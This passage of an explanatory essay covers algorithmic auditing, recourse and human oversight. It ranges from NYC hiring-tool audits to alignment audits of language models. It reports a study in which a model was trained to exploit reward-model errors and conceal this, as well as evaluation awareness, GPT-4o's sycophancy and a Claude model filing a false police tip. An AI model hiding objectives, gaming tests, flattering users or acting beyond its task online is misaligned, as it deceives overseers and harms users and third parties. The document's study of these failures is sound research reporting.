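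The city keeps no public collection of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching company websites for them. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together.

Many of the ratios are unreliable because the auditors did not know who the applicants were. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than it was recorded for. The law tells auditors to leave these people out of the calculation and report how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much they could matter. If s members of a group advanced out of n known applicants, and x more applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

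s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower figure applies if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them, and the upper figure applies if they all belong to the group and the tool advanced them. If 50 people of unknown sex had also applied in the example above, the women's selection rate could range from 40/150 to 90/150, and the impact ratio from 0.53 to 1.2 with the men's rate held at 0.5.

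In the audits that gave enough information for this calculation, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the applicants whose group was unknown are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

An employer can also post an audit that contains little or no data of its own, because the law allows auditors to pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably included results from the same underlying analyses. Auditors who lack enough real records may use "test data", and 16% of the reports relied on it. One such audit gave invented applicants scores from a random number generator, so its results contained no information about the tool.

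### Employers that publish nothing

Published audits are also a small and probably unrepresentative sample. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for the required documents from 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

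These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different obligations, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may not use such a tool at all. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

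Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines, which total at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Some thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. This is consistent with the 53% in the later study, which counted whole audits, because a report contained about 30 ratios on average and a few low ones can therefore affect a large share of reports.

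The city did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had examined 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also made test calls to the city's 311 line to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

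That last detail comes from *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post by Timko and Schmidt for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits. They report that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but would not study why it received so few complaints or fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had found.

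The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes different approaches in other states. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited it. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 requires no audit, only notice to applicants and employees, although courts may consider evidence that an employer tested for bias.

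### Checking a system against its own label

An honest audit of complete data can still pass a harmful system if the auditor measures errors against the label the system was trained to predict. The health algorithm was nearly calibrated on cost, for example, while it badly underestimated how ill Black patients were. The reason follows from the equation label = target + error. Suppose that people in groups A and B with the same score R have the same average label, so the system passes. Then

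E[target | R, B] − E[target | R, A] = E[error | R, A] − E[error | R, B]

The difference in the target between the groups equals the difference in label error, with the groups reversed. In the invented care program, the label was accurate for group A and half a point too low for group B. An auditor who used that label would find no difference between the groups at any score, although group B's need for care was half a point higher at each one.

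The impact ratio avoids this trap because it does not use a label. In the care program, 228 people from A and 72 from an equally large group B got places, so the ratio was 0.32 and an auditor would have seen the problem at once. But the ratio is a good guide only when the groups have similar needs or qualifications. In the health study, Black patients were about 12% of all patients and 17.7% of those whom the algorithm automatically enrolled in the selection process, so it picked them about one and a half times as often as white patients. An auditor would have calculated an impact ratio of about 0.65, with white patients as the disadvantaged group, and a hospital that acted on that number would have made the harm worse.

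The patients' health records, a second measure of the target, exposed the bias. An auditor can use such a measure only if someone has collected it and the owner shares it. Local Law 144 requires neither, so its audits cannot show whether the people a tool rejects would have done the job well.

### Turning the test into a target

The impact ratio is itself a proxy for fair treatment, and a company can optimize it to get a good result. Gerchick and colleagues mention the risk of "discrimination-hacking", or d-hacking, in which auditors choose the data or model that gives the most flattering fairness figures. The name comes from p-hacking, which means rerunning a statistical analysis until it gives a publishable result.

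Suppose that a tool advances 50% of men and 37.5% of women in the long run, so its true impact ratio is 0.75. In a random sample of 100 men and 100 women, the measured ratio will reach the passing mark of 0.8 about 35% of the time. A company that draws five separate samples, perhaps from different months or job categories, has an 88% chance that at least one passes, and it can publish that one. This is best-of-n selection applied to an audit, and it raises the reported ratio without changing how the tool treats anyone. Sampling noise also affects honest companies, since a tool that treats men and women identically would still fall below 0.8 for one sex or the other in about 11% of such samples.

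No study has found a New York employer doing this. Wright and colleagues point to precedents, including research that found polluting companies and their outside auditors reporting false data. They also note that measurements tend to become unreliable near a threshold that matters, which is another instance of Goodhart's law. Because the audit covers only the tool, a company can also meet the threshold without helping anyone, for instance by letting more women through the automated screen and then rejecting them at the interview.

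Larger samples would reduce the noise. Selective reporting is harder to prevent, because readers cannot tell how many analyses an auditor ran. A regulator could require companies to register the data and method before the audit and publish every result. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, permanent copies of old audits, and a registered audit for each tool before an employer may use it. Audits also need to have consequences. Amsterdam abandoned a welfare-fraud model after the city's own tests found bias, but Local Law 144 does not require employers to act on an auditor's findings.

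### Looking for hidden objectives

An auditor of a language model often has no equivalent of the selection rate. The model may have learned an objective that its developers did not intend and that ordinary tests do not reveal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a model such an objective to test whether auditors could detect it. They first trained the model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited errors that were described in the documents but that it had not been trained to exploit.

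Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it. Those three searched the training data, tried prompts meant to expose the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

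Because the researchers had planted the objective, they knew the right answer, which real auditors never do. The comparison between teams is only suggestive, since the four teams may have differed in skill as well as access. The task may also have been easier than a real audit, because the training data contained documents describing the errors the model was exploiting, and a team could find them by searching the text. If an objective emerged by accident from ordinary training, the training data might not contain any documents describing it.

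### Evaluators inside AI companies

Most real alignment audits also examine the company's own argument that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how such an argument is built. One of its main claims is that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour widely and that Anthropic has not noticed. The report supports this with four claims about earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models, and tests of those models. Each claim alone supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

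Four moderately strong arguments can add up to a very strong one, but only if they do not all fail for the same reason. If earlier and current models both behaved well because they recognized the tests, two of the four arguments would fail together. A panel of reward models has the same problem when its members share errors.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the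 public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing their text. Still, a harsher review might not have been published.

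In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Six people from METR now use the company's equipment, office space and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive information. Other evaluators, including the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

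OpenAI followed in November with the agreements described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Under them, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Redactions can matter a great deal even without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to say that this evidence had been redacted, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing from the public case, but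 they can't check the conclusions themselves.

The arrangement still left METR free to disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. The review gives readers an expert's conclusion with some of the evidence removed, unlike a New York bias audit, which gives them figures with little guidance on what to conclude.

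One remedy for the second problem is to have the same outsiders examine several companies. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that METR ran in those months with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Readers without access to the evidence can still check whether METR judges competitors by the same standard.

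### When a model recognizes the test

A language model may detect that a situation looks artificial and behave differently, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. Hiring audits do not have this problem, and better access does not by itself solve it.

Suppose that a model recognizes a fraction q of the tests and always behaves well in those. In situations that it takes to be real, it misbehaves at a rate m. The auditor will then observe

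observed rate = (1 − q) × m

If a model recognizes 90% of the tests and behaves well on those, an observed misbehaviour rate of 1% means a true rate of 10%. Recognition also weakens the evidence from a clean record. When a model behaves well in 300 tests and recognizes none of them, an auditor can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 1% of the time. If it recognized 270 of them, only 30 tests were informative, and the limit rises to about 10%. If it recognized all of them, the auditor has learned nothing about its behaviour outside tests.

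The auditor also does not know q. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, but a model could notice without writing it down, so counting such remarks gives only a rough estimate of q. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk report and accepts that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. When a model recognises a test, its behaviour there is a poor proxy for its behaviour at work. The test can make the model look better than it is, or worse if the model treats an obviously artificial scenario as a game in which nobody can get hurt.

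Auditors can make their tests more realistic, keep them secret so that they don't appear in training data, and examine how models behave in ordinary use. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was low, it considered several of the supporting claims weak. It agreed with the overall conclusion partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Ordinary use gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested, and produces far more conversations than any auditor could arrange. But the absence of incidents is reassuring only if someone would have noticed them, and a few weeks of everyday requests may include no situation in which serious misbehaviour would be advantageous. Evidence from training data and from a model's internal activity helps because it depends less directly on the model's behaviour.

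### Whether audits transfer

Independent access is useful in both fields because outputs alone can leave out information that auditors need. Auditors of hiring tools have struggled to get data from the vendors that built them, and the team with the least access failed to find the hidden objective. Access is not enough without expertise, as New York's department showed when it missed problems in audits that were already public. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

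A second measure of the target can also be used in AI alignment, though researchers usually have to create one. Marks and colleagues did so by planting an objective in a model, and their method would work well for auditing hiring tools. A regulator could give auditors a screening tool with a known bias and see which of them reported it. An auditor that tested the tool on random numbers would miss the bias and might lose its licence. At present, employers in New York can choose an auditor without knowing whether that auditor has ever detected anything.

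A single outcome statistic transfers poorly from audits of decision systems to audits of AI models. The impact ratio describes the selection of applicants, which is a frequent event, by a tool that may stay the same for a year. A language model's most serious failures may be very rare, and they depend on the instructions and tools that users give it. Even if a model passes all 300 of an auditor's tests without recognizing any of them as tests, it could still misbehave in almost 1% of real tasks, or nearly 10,000 times in a million. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time the results appear.

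Alignment audits lack the legal force of the New York law. In principle, the city can fine an employer that fails to publish audit results, whereas METR works inside Anthropic because the company invited it. Anthropic and other companies have pledged in an agreement with the White House to work with outside evaluators, but they could break a pledge more easily than a law. A requirement to register every audit before it begins would be easy to introduce in either field and would expose companies that pay for an audit and then withhold the results.

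## Contesting decisions and obtaining recourse

A rejected borrower gains little from knowing that an auditor examined the lender's model. The borrower wants a different decision, and there are two ways to get one. Recourse is the ability to change a future decision, for example by paying off a debt and applying again. Contestability is the ability to change a past decision, for example by showing that the debt belongs to someone else with the same name.

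In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) call recourse forward-looking and contestability backward-looking. Recourse also assumes that the decision was correct and the applicant has to change, whereas a person who contests a decision argues that the institution got it wrong. If a lender offers only recourse, applicants may spend months making up for the lender's mistake.

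### The cheapest change that flips a decision

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, treat recourse as an optimization problem. Suppose that x is what the lender knows about an applicant, f is the lender's model and a is a set of changes to x. The task is to

minimize cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

The goal is to find the easiest change that turns the rejection into an approval. A(x) contains only changes that the applicant could make. For example, nobody can get younger, a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and the number of credit cards has to be a whole number.

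Ustun and colleagues solve the problem for linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and approve applicants whose total reaches a cutoff. For these models, a standard solver either finds the easiest change that would get an applicant approved or proves that none exists. In their hypothetical example, a rejected applicant has five credit cards, $3,250 of debt, and no savings or retirement account. The applicant could get approved by cutting the cards to three, by reducing the debt to $1,000, or by opening both accounts. Ustun and colleagues call such a list a flipset and suggest adding it to the notices that American lenders must already send to rejected applicants. These notices give the main reason for the decision but often no useful advice.

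To measure how hard a change is, they compare the applicant with the rest of the population:

cost = the largest value of |Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ) − Qⱼ(xⱼ)| over all features j

Qⱼ gives a value's percentile as a fraction. If the smallest change required is 0.25, the applicant has to move at least one feature by 25 percentiles.

This measure reveals problems that accuracy does not show. Using data on 30,000 credit card customers, Ustun and colleagues varied a setting that controls how many features a model relies on. The error rate hardly changed, but the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and some people could no longer do anything to get approved. The cause was a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted, which no later behaviour can change. A lender could replace it with one that records only recent defaults. Ustun and colleagues also trained a model on a second dataset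 without people under 35. The median cost for young adults was 0.66 under this model, compared with 0.14 under a model trained with them included, although both models approved the same share of people overall.

### Raising the score without becoming a better borrower

The formula does not require that a change make the applicant more likely to repay. One of Ustun and colleagues' flipsets, for a 28-year-old, includes raising the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. The model's score is a proxy for the chance of repayment, and an applicant who looks for the easiest way to raise the score is optimizing that proxy, much as an AI system does when it hacks a reward.

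*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its model has learned that good candidates tend to have a master's degree in software engineering or a busy record on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A rejected applicant could earn the degree or add code to GitHub more often. The degree is a cause of ability because it teaches programming. GitHub activity is an effect of ability, and people can fake it with tools that make daily contributions automatically.

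The difference matters once the company retrains its model. Suppose 100 applicants have busy GitHub records, 80 of them are good programmers, and the company interviews applicants whose chance of being good is at least 50%. Then 200 rejected applicants, 20 of them good programmers, install the tool. The busy group now has 300 members, of whom 100 are good, or 33%. The retrained model stops rewarding GitHub activity, so the 200 gain nothing and the original 80 good programmers may lose their interviews. Suppose instead that the 200 earn the degree, and 140 of them become good programmers. They join 100 existing degree holders, of whom 80 are good. Now 220 of the 300 are good, or 73%, and the retrained model still rewards the degree.

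König and colleagues prove that advice can defeat itself in this way if it targets effects of ability, or if the choice of advice depends on them. They recommend advising people to change only causes. One method that does so looks for the cheapest action that satisfies

P(qualified afterwards | x, do(a)) ≥ t

Here do(a) means that the person really carries out the change, with all its consequences, and t is the chance of success the adviser wants. Ordinary recourse requires only a favorable decision from the model.

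Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, let a lender design its model and its advice together. In their framework, an action changes a person's features by Δx, including any knock-on effects, since more education may raise income and more income may raise savings. It also changes the true outcome, such as the ability to repay, by Δy. If the model gives the features weights w, then

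gain in score = w · Δx

real improvement = Δy

Opening dummy credit card accounts can raise the score while Δy stays at zero. People's responses to the lender's advice change its data, so the lender retrains on the new data, issues new advice, and repeats until retraining no longer changes the model.

Avasarala and colleagues tried this on a partly simulated loan dataset and on records from 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. Models that accounted for people's responses predicted outcomes better than a model that did not, and their advantage grew as the responses became stronger. But on the simulated data, one of the two retraining procedures never converged when responses were strong. The method also requires knowing which features affect which others. The researchers assumed a causal graph, which a real lender could easily get wrong. No borrower in either experiment followed the advice,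 so there is no evidence yet that people who follow it repay more often.

### Too many people following the same advice

Applicants who really improve can still be rejected when places are limited. Suppose a university admits 100 of its 1,000 applicants. Everyone admitted scored above 70, so the university tells the rest to aim for 70. The next year, 200 of them reapply with scores of exactly 70. If 100 new applicants are as strong as the students admitted the year before, the new applicants fill every place and all 200 are rejected again.

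Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, tested recourse advice on four real and two simulated datasets. The model stayed the same, but the cutoff rose as people improved, because only a fixed share of them could succeed. Advice to reach the old cutoff took effort to follow and barely raised the acceptance rate among those initially rejected. More ambitious advice helped but required more effort. In one test on income data, allowing larger changes raised the rate from 9.6% to 51.4%, while average effort grew more than twentyfold. Setting one higher target for everybody achieved about the same rate with little more than half that effort.

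People who gain this way displace others. If 40% of people can succeed, as in most of Jabbari's tests, at most two thirds of those initially rejected could get in, and only if everyone accepted before lost their place. The gains can also be unequal. On one dataset, the method gave advice to 84% of the rejected men who could reach the old cutoff but only 67% of the women who could, and it raised men's acceptance rate about twice as much as women's.

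A simulation study, *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023), found that recourse stayed reliable over time only under a few specific conditions. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) proposes advice meant to stay valid for a set period, so that people have time to act on it. A university could keep its advice valid without a new algorithm by holding the old cutoff for anyone who follows it, but it would then have to add places or reject stronger candidates.

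### Evidence that a decision was wrong

Contesting a decision takes evidence, and Huang and Grote point out that the person affected has to find it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence ought to persuade an institution by its own standards. A lender wants to approve people who will repay. It cannot see the future, so it approves people whose chance of repayment is above some threshold τ. It doesn't know that chance either, so it uses a model's estimate based on the information it has on file. There are therefore three decisions to compare:

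- Ideal: approve if the person will repay.
- Justified: approve if P(repay | x) > τ, where x is the truth about the person's features.
- Actual: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the lender's model and x̃ is the information on file.

The simplest evidence against a decision is an error in the applicant's file. If correcting the error would change the model's output, the lender can keep its decision only by admitting that it distrusts its own model. To make this argument, applicants need to see their data and find out what the model would have decided with the correct values. Freiesleben and colleagues want institutions to let people run such tests, and Huang and Grote similarly propose allowing each person a limited number of queries.

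Disagreement between models is another ground. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, and equally accurate models can disagree about a particular person. Suppose that a lender trains 100 such models, and 35 would approve an applicant while 65 would reject her. Whichever answer is justified, all the models that give the other answer are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about her. In general,

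chance of error ≥ min(share of models that approve, share that reject)

This is a good reason to look at her case again, but it doesn't prove the rejection was wrong, because the 65 may be right. Agreement among the models doesn't prove a decision was right either, since they may all share an error in the label.

People can also bring evidence that the model never considered. If software flags a student for cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra information never makes decisions worse on average, provided the institution uses it as well as possible. An ordinary model has no input for notes and drafts, so a person has to judge them, perhaps with the help of a structured argument.

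The explanations that software commonly produces are weaker evidence. Suppose a tool reports that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. That looks like a mistake in the model, but the mistake may affect only people similar to her, and her own rejection may still be justified. Freiesleben and colleagues show that several popular kinds of explanation have this limitation, even when the person is right about the mistake.

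People can use all of this evidence to hold an institution to its own aims, but it does not help parents who think foster placement is the wrong thing to predict. The evidence also works best when the institution wants to get decisions right, and Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should supply it and mediate when the institution does not.

### What European law provides

European Union law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. It generally forbids these decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organization that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person give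 their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened these protections. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. In February 2025, it ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that people in her position have a right to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, and that a mathematical formula is not enough. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may also entitle people to test a model with other values and to learn how far equally good models disagree, but this goes beyond the two rulings.

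Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organization bases a significant decision on certain high-risk systems, including many used for hiring, credit and public benefits. The person affected can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but Article 86 does not give them a right to have the decision changed. *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the article applies even if a human makes the final decision.

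A 2026 amendment has made it unclear when people can use this right. The amendment, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The postponement covers three sections of the Act's third chapter, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since August 2, 2026. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems are among those postponed, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows. A lender could therefore argue that it owes no explanation before December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by that date will have to meet the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially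 modifies them afterwards, although separate rules apply to systems meant for public authorities.

The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change the GDPR. The European Commission had proposed a separate bill that would rewrite the GDPR's Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the new text would no longer treat the automated decisions it covers as forbidden with limited exceptions. By March 2026, a draft under discussion among EU governments appeared to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

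### How often harm leads to redress

A right to contest is worth little if nothing happens afterwards. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, examined the aftermath of 1,060 incidents in AIAAIC, a public collection of harms involving AI and algorithms. They found the following responses:

| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 51.0% |
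| Investigation | 33.7% |
| Legal action | 16.6% |
| Removal of content or product recall | 11.4% |
| Fine, prosecution or other penalty | 10.8% |
| Change to the system's design | 10.6% |
| Change in law or policy | 7.5% |
| Compensation | 6.1% |
| Withdrawal of a product or feature | 4.4% |

About 25% of incidents led to some remedy, but that figure includes fines, which generally go to the state, and recalls, which mainly protect other people. Only compensation goes to those who were harmed, and it appeared in 65 incidents. In one, a background-check company and its subsidiary provided $10.5 million to people harmed by inaccurate reports. Public statements often denied or justified what had happened.

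The incidents come mostly from news reports, so the figures do not describe AI harm in general. Companies have more reason to respond when journalists are watching, which suggests that most victims do worse than these figures show. But a company that quietly refunds a customer would not appear in the data. A language model did most of the classification and agreed with human coders on 87% of the actions in a test sample, so the smaller percentages are approximate.

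### Ratings, rollbacks and a false police tip

Someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot usually has no formal decision to appeal. They can reword the question or report the answer, and the developer may later correct the model. Such reports can also contribute to bad answers, as OpenAI's experience in April 2025 showed.

On April 25, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well on OpenAI's usual tests,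 and users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

A thumbs-down is a small complaint, and when a developer uses it as a reward signal, training favours answers that attract fewer complaints. Flattery can achieve this without improving the answers, because a user who is pleased with bad advice has no reason to press the button. The examples of absurd flattery that users posted online were a more useful warning, because the model had not been trained to prevent such posts.

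OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours. Few appeals are resolved that quickly, and the rollback also helped users who had never complained. But it could not undo anything people had already done on the model's advice.

Harm to outsiders can take much longer to notice. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions by Claude on real websites. The company called their impact minimal,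 but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The police had no thumbs-down button for flagging the model's output, and a tip submitted through a web form does not normally show which company's model wrote it. Anthropic was much better placed to connect the tip to the model. If the tip had named a suspect and an investigator had believed it, the suspect might never have learned where the accusation came from.

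Disclosure rules could shorten such delays, but they are still being developed. The EU's AI Act contains a duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to the authorities. The European Commission consulted on draft guidance in September 2025 but had not published the final version when the Future of Privacy Forum described the timetable after the July 2026 amendment. A report to the authorities also may not reach the person who was harmed.

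### Knowing, complaining and being restored

Whether these remedies would work in the other field depends on whether harmed people find out, have somewhere to complain, and can get back what they lost.

| Who was affected | Did they know? | Could they complain? | What could anyone restore? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rejected borrower in the EU | Yes, though perhaps not why | Yes, if Article 22 applies | The loan |
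| Brian Russell, wrongly accused of benefit fraud in Michigan | Yes | Yes, but clearing him took two years | His name, but not the two years |
| A patient whom the health algorithm ranked too low | Probably not | Only if they found out | Future care, but not care already missed |
| A user whom GPT-4o flattered | Often not | Yes, through ratings that also trained the model | The earlier model, but not choices already made |
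| The Philadelphia police | Apparently not for two months | Only once they knew the source | Little needed restoring |

Recourse transfers poorly to language models. If a chatbot refuses to tell a nurse what dose of a drug is dangerous, the easiest change that gets an answer might be to add the words "I am a nurse", which anyone can type. A developer who published a flipset for refusals would be publishing instructions for getting around them. Proof of a nursing licence would be harder to fake and would give the developer accurate information about the person, but it would require a way to check identities.

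Contestability is more promising where an AI system does something specific to an identifiable person or organization. Developers could have their agents attach a name and a contact address to anything they submit to a website, and keep records that let a reviewer trace a complaint to the run that caused it. The Philadelphia police could then have complained on the first day. These measures would not help people who never see what an agent did, so developers would also have to search their own records for mistakes and notify the people affected. For chatbots, developers should keep at least some complaints out of training, so that reviewers can still use them to find problems the training rewards don't capture.

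Rollback could also be useful in lending. A lender that discovers a fault in a new model can return to the old one overnight if it has kept a copy. Because it also has the names and applications of everyone the faulty model rejected, it can reconsider them all and write to those who should have got a loan, without waiting for anyone to complain.

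## Human review and scalable oversight

Appeals rely on the person affected to notice a mistake, and many people never respond. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* that only 6% of defendants respond in debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. An institution can instead have someone check an algorithm's recommendations before they take effect. Many laws require such a reviewer, often called a human in the loop. Reviewers do catch errors, but much less reliably than the laws assume, and they do best when a recommendation is easier to check than to produce. Alignment researchers are trying to keep checking easier than producing for AI systems whose work is too difficult for a reviewer to judge unaided.

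### How often reviewers catch errors

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasize that staff can use their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". An institution can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything, although the SCHUFA ruling has made this harder in the EU.

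Green found little evidence that discretion or meaningful input protects people either. London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct about three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. Staff who used the Allegheny child welfare tool did override many of its errors, but the doctors who did little to correct the health algorithm were more typical.

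Newer experiments mostly support Green. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI system or a discriminatory one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. The fair system did reduce gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to EU Policy Lab's (2025) summary of the study. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring experiment with a stronger effect, in which people chose equally across groups without AI but chose the candidates favoured by a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time when they used it.

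Reviewers may also fail to correct the recommendations that most need it. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found that the 292 participants in an online prediction task were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people checking AI-suggested labels corrected fewer of them when a correction took extra work.

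A reviewer can also make decisions worse by overriding good advice. Suppose that a yes-or-no decision has a right answer, and that the algorithm finds it with probability q. Review improves accuracy only if

(1 − q) × override rate when the algorithm is wrong > q × override rate when it is right

If an algorithm is right 90% of the time, a reviewer must override its wrong recommendations at more than nine times the rate of its right ones to improve accuracy, and at 99% the ratio must exceed 99. Review therefore gets harder as algorithms improve, unless the remaining mistakes are easy to recognize or so serious that catching them justifies many needless overrides. A study cited in *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, found that some judges did outperform the algorithm's recommendations.

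### Giving reviewers something they can check

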